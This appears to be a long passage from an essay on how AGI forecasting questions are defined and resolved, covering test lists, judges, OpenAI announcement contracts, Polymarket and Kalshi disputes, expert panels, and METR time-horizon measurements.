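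Scores can depend on similar details. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Anyone writing a question with a pass mark of 90% would need to specify which setup counted. Even experienced forecasters miss such gaps. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August AI had proved dozens of theorems and the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but on closer inspection the author found the case more ambiguous.

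Bosse and colleagues tested whether AI could write questions that people can settle. They gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and the agents searched the web and produced 14,073 draft questions with precise rules. Other agents rated the drafts on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could find the answer. The researchers kept only drafts with the best rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about one draft in nine.

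Once the outcomes were known, an expert settled a random sample of 100 AI-written questions by hand and concluded that three should be annulled. Assuming beforehand that every annulment rate was equally likely, the researchers estimated the true rate as (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 3.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. That interval just includes the historical rate for human-written questions on Metaculus, which they put at about 8%. The comparison also favors the AI because its questions concerned events no more than about three months away, while Metaculus has questions that stay open for decades.

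All three annulments happened because the data the question relied on were unavailable. In two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the figure, and in the third a government shutdown stopped its collection. The end of the Loebner Prize was the same kind of failure, and the risk grows the longer a question stays open.

These results support the claim that people can usually get a checkable target if they want one, since more than nine in ten questions pass on either estimate. They don't show whether the targets are worth forecasting. The South China Sea question would count as a success by this measure, because the fishing boat accident settles it. When outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the AI-written questions, they rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and marked down another 25 as trivial or uninteresting.

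### Passing without generality, and generality without passing

Critics of the AGI questions object that passing every test doesn't make a system general. Apart from the Turing test, the weak list consists of narrow tasks, and success at them doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. The tasks in both Metaculus questions are also short, so a system might complete them all and still be unable to do most office jobs, which involve projects lasting weeks or months.

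Short tests work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together. A student who does well in SAT mathematics can usually also follow a long argument, learn a new board game and plan a trip, so an examiner can infer a great deal from a three-hour test. AI systems acquire their abilities differently, so the inference is weaker for them. In a post quoted by *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), the psychologist Valerio Capraro argues that a good benchmark score is different from an ability to handle novelty, and that two systems can produce the same answer in entirely different ways.

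Defenders of the lists reply that the critics overlook the word "unified". A calculator, a chess program and a chatbot could pass many tests between them, but one system that handles conversation, mathematics and an unfamiliar game, and can discuss what it is doing, is likely to be able to do a lot else. This reply has some force. Traders have treated the requirement as a real obstacle, and one of them cited it, along with Montezuma's Revenge, as a reason to bet against Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

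However, the requirement concerns how the system is built, not how it is trained. A company could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that could explain its answers but might be no better than before at anything else. When a critic raised this possibility in an online discussion, a defender conceded the point but said nobody seemed to have done it.

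The models that Mollick credited were general chatbots that their makers hadn't built to satisfy Metaculus, so AI hasn't passed these tests by the feared shortcut. But few people called GPT-4 or GPT-4.5 an AGI, even though each was clearly a single system that could talk about its work. The tests they passed were so easy that systems that weren't general could pass them too, and requiring a single unified system can't fix that.

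Superforecasters apparently expected a gap between passing the tests and reaching AGI. In the XPT, they gave even odds that a system would pass the four tests on the advanced-AI list by 2060. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or an equally profound transformation of society. Some of the difference reflects the time a capability needs to spread through the economy, but the superforecasters can't have thought that passing the four tests amounted to AGI in this sense.

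Some newer tests are designed to measure generality more directly. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzles so that a system can't succeed by recalling similar ones, and ARC Prize set the human baseline with nearly 500 members of the public. Astra's score was near-perfect, but Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes ARC Prize as saying that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the magazine that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably rules out any single test.

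Failing a system that has general intelligence is at least as common an error as passing one that lacks it. A blind mathematician would fail the Atari test, but few people would conclude that the mathematician lacked general intelligence. An AI may fail that test because its makers never tried the game, or fail a Turing test because they trained it to admit to being an AI. A longer list includes more tests that an AI could fail for such reasons, which can delay the date when it passes them all.

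One remedy is to tolerate a few failures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and, as AGI Society notes, counted completing just eight as strong evidence of generality. Suppose a general system had a 90% chance of completing each task, independently of the others. It would complete all ten only 35% of the time, but at least eight 93% of the time. The lower pass mark would also admit more systems that aren't general, so it suits a list whose tasks are each hard to pass by narrow training. The weak AGI question instead requires a system to pass every test, though most of its tests are easy.

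Another remedy is to choose tests from a theory rather than from existing benchmarks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) graded GPT-4 and GPT-5 across ten mental domains using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most clinical intelligence tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and then into narrow ones such as induction and associative memory, which makes the list less arbitrary and its gaps easier to spot. But psychologists derived those divisions from people, whose abilities correlate in ways that an AI's may not. Grading by percentage also avoids the all-or-nothing problem, but to estimate a date, a forecaster still has to know which percentage counts as AGI.

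## The view that a judge can decide later

Anyone who chooses the tests years in advance has to guess which ones will still matter, and Montezuma's Revenge was a bad guess for the weak AGI question. The alternative is to leave the definition loose and name someone to apply it later. Courts work this way when they ask whether a driver took reasonable care. Lawmakers can't list every careless thing a driver might do, so they leave the decision to people who have heard what happened.

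The main argument for treating AGI the same way is that later judges will know more. By 2030 they will have seen which abilities tend to go together in AI systems and which tests companies trained their models to pass. They could excuse a failure at an old video game, or refuse to count a model that had learned the tests and little else. Loose wording also keeps a question close to what people care about. Someone who wants to know when AI will transform research can think about that instead of how many rooms a program must explore in a 1984 video game.

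Precise wording has limits. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column about prediction markets, reports that its writer asked Polymarket, one of the two largest such markets, for new features and was told that the staff were too busy making the rules clearer. Traders still find gaps in the rules because nobody can describe every possible state of the world beforehand.

The cost of relying on a judge is resolution risk, which is greatest when the judge is ill-informed or profits from one answer.

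### A definition nobody could test in full

The superintelligence question on Metaculus has a long definition but still leaves most of the decision to a judge. A superintelligent AI must be able to perform any task that humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The examples include competing in the top ranks of physical sports and e-sports, preparing and serving food, providing psychotherapeutic support, creating original art, and making discoveries that could win a 2021 Nobel Prize.

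Fixing the year prevents the standard from rising if people learn to do new things, perhaps with AI's help. But "any task" covers far more than anyone could check, and on a literal reading a single failure disqualifies the system. A judge would have to sample tasks and decide which failures to forgive. Some tasks, such as serving on a jury, seem to require a human by their nature. The judge must also decide whether "humans" includes organizations, since Airbus could build a passenger jet in 2021 but no individual could.

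The standard of "the best humans" is hard to apply to therapists or waiters because, unlike chess or tennis players, they have no rankings. In the Nobel example, a judge must guess what a prize committee would have done, although real committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery holds up. The standard is also lower in the examples of software and AI design, which require only "professional-level" ability, well short of the best.

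The AI may design specialized systems instead of doing everything itself, so one robot could beat professional footballers while another performed brain surgery. This is looser than the weak AGI question, which demands a single unified system, and probably better, since the world would change about as much either way. But the judge must decide whether somebody has to build the robots or a convincing design is enough.

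The question's author foresaw that nobody would be able to identify the moment when an improving AI became able to do everything, and so added a time limit. The AI qualifies if it can already do any given task or could learn to do it in less than seven days. The natural reading applies this limit to each task separately, so a system that needed just under a week for each of a thousand skills would qualify, though it would take about 19 years to learn them one after another. The rule also covers what the AI *could* learn, so a judge might accept an AI without a demonstration.

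During that week, the AI should have access to the internet and to computing power and other resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. This clause prevents a developer from disqualifying a capable system by locking it down for safety. But AI systems run on anything from a phone to a data center, so the judge has to choose which AIs to compare it with.

The question counts the months from weak AGI to superintelligence, with the start date set by a list of tests and the end date by a judgment. Suppose a system able to pass the weak AGI tests exists in January 2026, nobody demonstrates this until September 2027, and superintelligence arrives in January 2030. The official answer will be 28 months, counted from the demonstration, although the real interval was 48.

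Vasco Grilo, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, proposed a bet related to this question. In the discussion, Grilo quoted the definition and said it pointed very much towards full automation, which is a fair reading of a list that runs from waiting tables to winning Nobel Prizes. But the definition describes what an AI can do, and someone else might take "full automation" to mean that machines have replaced human workers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a smaller difference in wording separated the medians by 69 years. Two people could therefore agree to a bet like Grilo's while each expects to win under a different reading. Metaculus' administrators could settle who pays, but the bettors wouldn't know in advance which reading the administrators would adopt.

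### Company announcements

One way to avoid interpreting "AGI" is to let a company interpret it. Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, both sell contracts that pay out if OpenAI announces AGI by a deadline. The Kalshi contract with the latest deadline, as shown in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays out if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029", and the outcome is "verified from OpenAI". In April 2026, prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

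Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or "an official representative" says by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the probability at 12% in early June. Late in 2025, according to The Information, the two exchanges had given 11% to 15% for an announcement in 2026. The price had hardly moved five months into the year, so traders must have come to think an announcement in the remaining months more likely than before.

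These contracts are easy to settle when a company says nothing. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trades on the previous year's Polymarket contract, with "Yes" shares selling for a tenth of a cent by the end. Kalshi changed its rules in late 2024 so that it can close a contract early once the event has happened. This suits announcements, which normally have an exact date.

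In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a statement much harder to classify. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." He went further in an interview that AGI Society quotes, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

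Holders of "Yes" shares on Polymarket had an argument, because a company's president is surely an official representative. Holders of "No" shares could answer that a personal opinion isn't a company announcement, and that Brockman had avoided making an announcement when directly invited to. News reports supported both sides. Constantin (2026) treated the remarks as a claim that Astra qualified in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Fried (2026) wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra might represent AGI.

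The disagreement matters because Polymarket's 2025 rules, which otherwise used the same wording, relied primarily on official information from OpenAI but also on "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket classes the 2026 contract as having several sources and no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Kalshi's rule is safer in this respect because it names only OpenAI, but someone still has to decide whether "Welcome to the AGI era" was an announcement or a slogan.

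### What a company gains by declaring AGI

A contract on an announcement prices the declaration, not the technology. The chance of a declaration is the chance that AGI arrives and the company declares it, plus the chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the company declares it anyway. Suppose one trader gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving this year, is sure that OpenAI would announce it, and sees a 10% chance of a premature announcement. That trader should pay about 12 cents for a share that pays a dollar. Another trader might give AGI a 60% chance, think OpenAI only 20% likely to announce it if it arrives, and rule out a premature announcement. That trader should also pay 12 cents, so the price doesn't reflect how much the two disagree about AI.

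OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how much a company's reasons for declaring AGI can change while the technology stays the same. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, their revenue-sharing arrangement was to last until an independent expert panel verified a declaration of AGI. Verification could also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. OpenAI therefore had reasons to declare early, and Microsoft had reasons to object. The panel was a sensible safeguard because it took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain.

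The arrangement lasted six months. Willison (2026) notes that on 27 February 2026 the companies said their definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms (OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. As Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out, these payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on AGI and the panel has no payments left to decide. OpenAI never formally gave the panel a declaration to verify.

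Anyone trading an announcement contract in early 2026 therefore had to consider what the companies' lawyers were negotiating. After April, declaring AGI no longer saved OpenAI any payments to Microsoft or risked a dispute with it, so the remaining incentive was publicity. Siegler argues that "AGI" had become a marketing term. But a company that claims to have built AGI may also attract regulators and lawsuits, so Siegler goes too far in saying that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using the term. Brockman's careful phrasing gave OpenAI much of the publicity and still let it deny that it had declared AGI.

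Executives can also decide such contracts on a whim, and an OpenAI executive could settle an AGI contract with one sentence. Astral Codex Ten describes a market of about $50,000 on the words people would use during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. At the end of the call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the market and read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking, and Web3" to make sure they counted. He later called this trolling.

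Employees who know what their company plans to announce can trade on it too. The Information reports that companies have been scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Insider trading is unfair to other traders but usually makes prices more accurate. For an announcement contract, though, the price only becomes a better forecast of what the company will announce, which is of little use to outsiders who read it as a forecast of AGI.

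### Polls of users

A poll takes the decision away from any one company or question writer. The Manifold market that dates AGI by a monthly poll also uses a second poll, on whether weak superintelligence exists. Traders bet on whether the two polls will reach their first majorities within six months of each other. The market's creator says other markets use arbitrary criteria chosen by one person, and prefers the consensus of the community. The market also pays "Yes" if a majority recognizes superintelligence before a majority recognizes AGI, even though that result would be contradictory.

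When the market opened, the trend in the AGI poll pointed to a majority in February 2025. But the poll tracked opinion, which may shift because AI has improved or because voters have relaxed their idea of AGI. Voters can also own shares in the outcome, and the rules don't stop them from voting to win their own bets.

Chance also affects the result, because the market uses the first month with more "Yes" than "No" votes. Suppose 45% of users believe that AGI exists, and a new random sample of 100 users votes each month. "Yes" then has about a 13% chance of winning in any one month, and a nearly 60% chance of winning at least once in six months. Real voters return from month to month, which makes the results steadier, but a rule requiring three majorities in a row would still be safer.

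### Appointed panels and later agreement

A smaller group can study the evidence before it votes. Some forecasters have proposed resolution councils, panels whose members give their best estimate when no published source will settle a question. Forecasters drafted a long list of AI questions for such a council, including in what year at least 15% of new American patents would be for designs generated mainly by AI, and what fraction of labor AI would automate by 2040.

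The drafters expected that settling the question about labor might take a small research project, which a council can do but a poll of users almost certainly won't. The council would estimate how many fewer hours of work it would take in a later year to produce what people produced in 2023, or a close substitute. No statistical agency publishes this figure. The council would also have to decide which substitutes are close enough. For example, McDonald's customers who order from a screen don't get the personal attention a waiter might give them, but the drafters would count the waiter's work as automated.

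A council helps only if waiting will reveal something. The drafters also asked how much risk of human extinction would come from the first training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, and conceded that a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters. AGI is a better subject for a council, since later judges will at least be able to examine the systems. But if the remaining disagreement is about what "general" means, more experience with the systems may not resolve it, and the council will just choose a definition.

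Under intersubjective resolution, the correct answer to a forecasting question is whatever informed people later agree it is. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this method in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the standing panel that produced the 2050 median for AGI. Its members forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, although it is disputed whether they go by the written definition or by the word "AGI".

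A majority rule handles disagreement better than a list of tests. Suppose five panelists would recognize AGI in 2026, 2028, 2033, 2040 and never. The panel would reach a majority in 2033, when the third panelist is convinced, and that date would be the same if the strictest panelist were convinced in 2100 instead of never. If the panel were replaced by five tests with those same dates, the list would never be complete, because no system would pass the last test. Forecasters can therefore concentrate on people with moderate views.

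The weakness is that everyone is forecasting an opinion. The median expert gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The remaining 20% covers both the chance that AGI won't exist and the chance that it will but people won't agree that it does, and the answer doesn't separate the two. The panel's membership will also have changed completely by 2100. If new members are mostly people who work with AI every day, they may be quicker or slower than today's experts to call it general, and a forecaster in 2026 can't know which. Metaculus has the same problem over a longer period, since the superintelligence question that casens opened in 2021 doesn't close until 2150.

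### The market whose creator left

On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally decides its outcome, but that person can disappear before doing so. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of a series of markets by a user called RemNi, with deadlines as late as 2048. Its description, written in 2023, required an AI that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can and "learn quickly, and learn from experience". RemNi deleted their account after hundreds of people had traded on the market.

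Traders then had a loose definition and nobody to interpret it. A moderator, dreev, suggested making the series follow another market, the one behind the AGI countdown clock on Manifold's site. That market depends on a demanding Turing test, in which experts would spend hours questioning both the AI and humans with science doctorates. The market was well known, and its owner could answer questions.

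Many traders objected. Some had apparently bet against AGI because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test as proof. One argued that the big AI companies were training their models not to deceive people, so relying on a test of deception would delay recognition of AGI by a year or two. The moderator thought everyone at least agreed that AGI must be able to pass such a test. Another trader disagreed, arguing that many humans would fail if the examiners suspected them of being machines.

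The other main candidate was the "drop-in remote worker", the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of an AI that a company could use like a new remote employee. This was ambiguous too. One trader took it to mean an AI that could do most or nearly all remote jobs. Another said that an AI could replace a programmer on one project without learning from experience, so it would be a remote worker but not meet RemNi's definition.

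The moderator disclosed a conflict of interest, having bet heavily that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next few years. The remote-worker definition seemed harder to satisfy and would have helped those bets, so the moderator leaned towards the Turing test to avoid accusations of bias. The candor was admirable, but the bets still influenced the moderator's judgment by pushing it away from the profitable answer.

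Canceling the markets would have avoided the choice, but one trader pointed out that it would take back profits people had made years earlier. Another asked why anything should change just because the creator had left. The moderator answered that nobody wanted to change the criteria, only to clarify phrases such as "learns quickly". For someone who has already bet, clarifying the criteria may differ little from changing them. Traders in 2023 were betting on RemNi's future opinion, which no later definition could replace.

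The market with the 2026 deadline was easy to judge, since traders gave it only a 1.1% chance and almost any definition would have produced the same answer. The choice of definition will matter much more for the markets with later deadlines, because by then some definitions may be met and others not.

### How exchanges settle disputes

Kalshi gives the decision to a member of staff, who compares what happened with the written rules. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an outcome, and if others dispute it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. Voters stake some of their UMA, and those on the losing side forfeit UMA to the winners.

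Each voter therefore wants to choose the answer most others will choose. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the true answer is usually the obvious one to converge on. Someone could buy a lot of UMA and vote for a false answer, but other holders would then have a reason to vote for the true one and collect the attacker's stake. Holders also want people to keep trusting the system, because UMA would lose value otherwise.

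The procedure works less well when no answer is obviously true. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended, and Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would wear one. When he wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organizations avoided the word "suit" and the voters ruled that it wasn't one. He kept wearing similar clothes over the following months, and journalists began to call them suits. The rules relied on media reports, which now supported "Yes", but the earlier ruling supported "No". Voters changed sides several times before settling on "No".

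An AGI contract could easily go the same way. Journalists already disagreed about Brockman's remarks on the day of the launch, and their use of "AGI" may become looser as people get used to better models. A contract that depends on press consensus could then resolve differently without any new statement from OpenAI.

A written definition doesn't always satisfy traders either. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket had to decide whether the raid was an invasion. Its rules required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and it decided that the raid didn't qualify. Kalshi ran into trouble with a rule that a market on the Oscars audience would settle when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published a preliminary number and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept to the first.

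The procedure itself broke down in only one of the disputes over wording that Astral Codex Ten describes. Holders of "Yes" shares in a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States forced a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended "No" with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket saw that "Yes" would win anyway and changed its recommendation to match.

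Polymarket settles roughly 1,000 markets each month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, and such failures are rare among them. But most of those markets concern things like sports results, which have official scores. A question about AGI is more like the one about Zelensky's jacket, because people can watch the same event and disagree about what to call it.

One proposed remedy, which Astral Codex Ten singles out as especially interesting, is to have language models write out every tedious edge case in advance. The Manifold market *AI singularity props* instead uses a model to clarify the rules after trading has begun. A trader asked the model what would count as an announcement of AGI by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replied that xAI must make an explicit claim through an official channel, such as its blog or a verified account, and that xAI's own definition of AGI would apply.

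## The view that the single milestone should be replaced

Question writers who use tests and those who appoint judges both want a single date for "AGI". Some forecasters think that date won't be useful however the question is worded or judged, and that people should predict something else.

### What is wrong with the usual targets

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has surveyed AI researchers about when they expect advanced AI, rejects both "AGI" and "transformative AI" as targets. "AGI" has no standard definition, and Stein-Perlman adds that people care about how capable a system is, not how general. One reader gave the example of Gato, a generalist DeepMind system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, though few people considered it an AGI.

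By definition, transformative AI would "precipitate" a change as large as the industrial revolution. Stein-Perlman doesn't know what a comparable change would look like, and also finds "precipitate" ambiguous. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have needed ten years to transform the world if progress had then stopped, while the AI of 2026 needs only one. The 2026 systems cause the change, although the 2025 systems could have. If the 2025 systems don't count as transformative, whether an AI is transformative depends partly on what other people build next. If they do count, the milestone may already have been reached, since some forecasters believe that existing AI would eventually transform the world.

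HLMI, the survey term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, is clearer, but Stein-Perlman objects that it will arrive after the developments people should be watching for. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before it is general by any definition.

Stein-Perlman, who admits to having no settled answer, wants a target that matters, that people can forecast easily, and that perhaps depends only on the AI and not on the rest of the world. These aims conflict. A benchmark score is easy to forecast but may not matter, and the loss of human control, which does matter, may happen too gradually to date. The alternatives include particular capabilities, effects on society and the conditions for a catastrophe. Knowing the order in which AI will reach several lesser levels, and the time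 between them, may also be more useful than knowing when it will reach the final level.

### The length of task an AI can complete

One replacement is a quantity that researchers can measure repeatedly. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

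METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

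ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable system has a higher *α*, and a larger *β* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of *α*/*β*.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On tasks of four and a half hours, GPT-5 should therefore succeed about 36% of the time.

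The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. On tasks close to its 50% horizon in length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every task of that length.

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

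A number like this gives forecasters quick feedback. In January 2026, when the best model managed about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too low. It now looks very accurate, because the November figure was 27 hours.

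But METR had added longer tasks in the meantime. Before that, it had few long tasks, so the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If Cotra had bet on the year-end figure, the two sides could have argued about which set of tasks should settle the bet.

### A series of dated predictions

Forecasters can also replace one distant milestone with many nearer ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 until superintelligence arrives in 2027 and includes numerical predictions for the years between. Two of its authors graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so 1 meant on pace and 0.5 meant half as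 fast.

The results varied widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas companies in the scenario reached that value in June.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they revised this to about 75% as more data came in. They got the February figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but they consider that method worse.

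The forecast depends on the grade. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which in their February estimate moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

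Still, graders have to decide what to compare. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Verbal predictions leave more room for judgment. The scenario predicted that coding AIs would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The authors doubted that people used coding AIs this way very much but considered the prediction correct in spirit, though a stricter grader could have marked it wrong.

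The grade also depends on the measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that AI was speeding up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. In November, METR examined this speedup at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the result as a roughly twofold speedup in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says this is several months ahead of the scenario.

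Companies publish narrower targets too. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This target is much clearer than "AGI", but Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned spending and volume, such as 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human work, and agents can do a lot of work without doing it well.

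### Scenarios with triggers

Sarma and colleagues would keep the forecasts but change how people use them. Defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a crisis is plausible and would matter enormously. Governments could likewise plan a response to each of several possible courses of AI progress, including a very fast one. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the future, because an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether any decision would alter that chance.

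Planners also need triggers, which are observable developments that would force them to reassess their plans. Examples from Sarma and colleagues are AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AGI is far away. The evidence planners act on should also suit the decision, so safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs.

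Officials can agree on such triggers without agreeing about AGI, but they still have to define the triggers. If "multiweek" means at least 80 hours of human work, METR's trend implies that AI will complete such projects with 50% success by about May 2027. If planners require 80% success, and the gap between the task lengths AI can complete at the two success rates is as large as it was for GPT-5, the date moves to early 2028.

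The trigger for AI research is harder to observe. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Even a known speedup wouldn't show how much of the research AI had automated. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, which would mean that AI had automated half of it. Research would also go twice as fast if AI halved the time people needed for every task, though AI might not have fully automated any of them.

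### Which tasks, which success rate and which humans

Time horizons look more objective than triggers, but METR has to choose the tasks, the success rate and the humans.

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It says that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For its November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. One asked AI models to design new evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

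Human time isn't always a good guide to how hard a task is for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 of METR's software tasks and found that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. METR found little correlation between human time and difficulty for AI on tasks about understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian report a similar result from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026), which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from many occupations.

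Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR (2026) notes that all of its tasks are self-contained. Researchers could reasonably extend the task set to longer projects in different ways and get quite different trends. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, even if someone measured one.

The success rate matters because users differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A programmer who checks every result may accept 50%, while a hospital might want 99%. GPT-5's curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but nobody can measure this properly. METR estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could reach 99%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

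The humans are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they don't know the project, so METR compares them to new hires. Someone who had worked on the same project for years would be faster. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measured times and used an expert's figure instead. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers.

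ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much some of these choices matter. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people fail more often at tasks that are harder than the times of successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

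On an exponential trend, a large error in the current value causes only a modest error in the forecast date. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current value. This advice is sound if horizons for the work that matters grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks, but whether they do is now in dispute.

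### Benchmark tasks and office work

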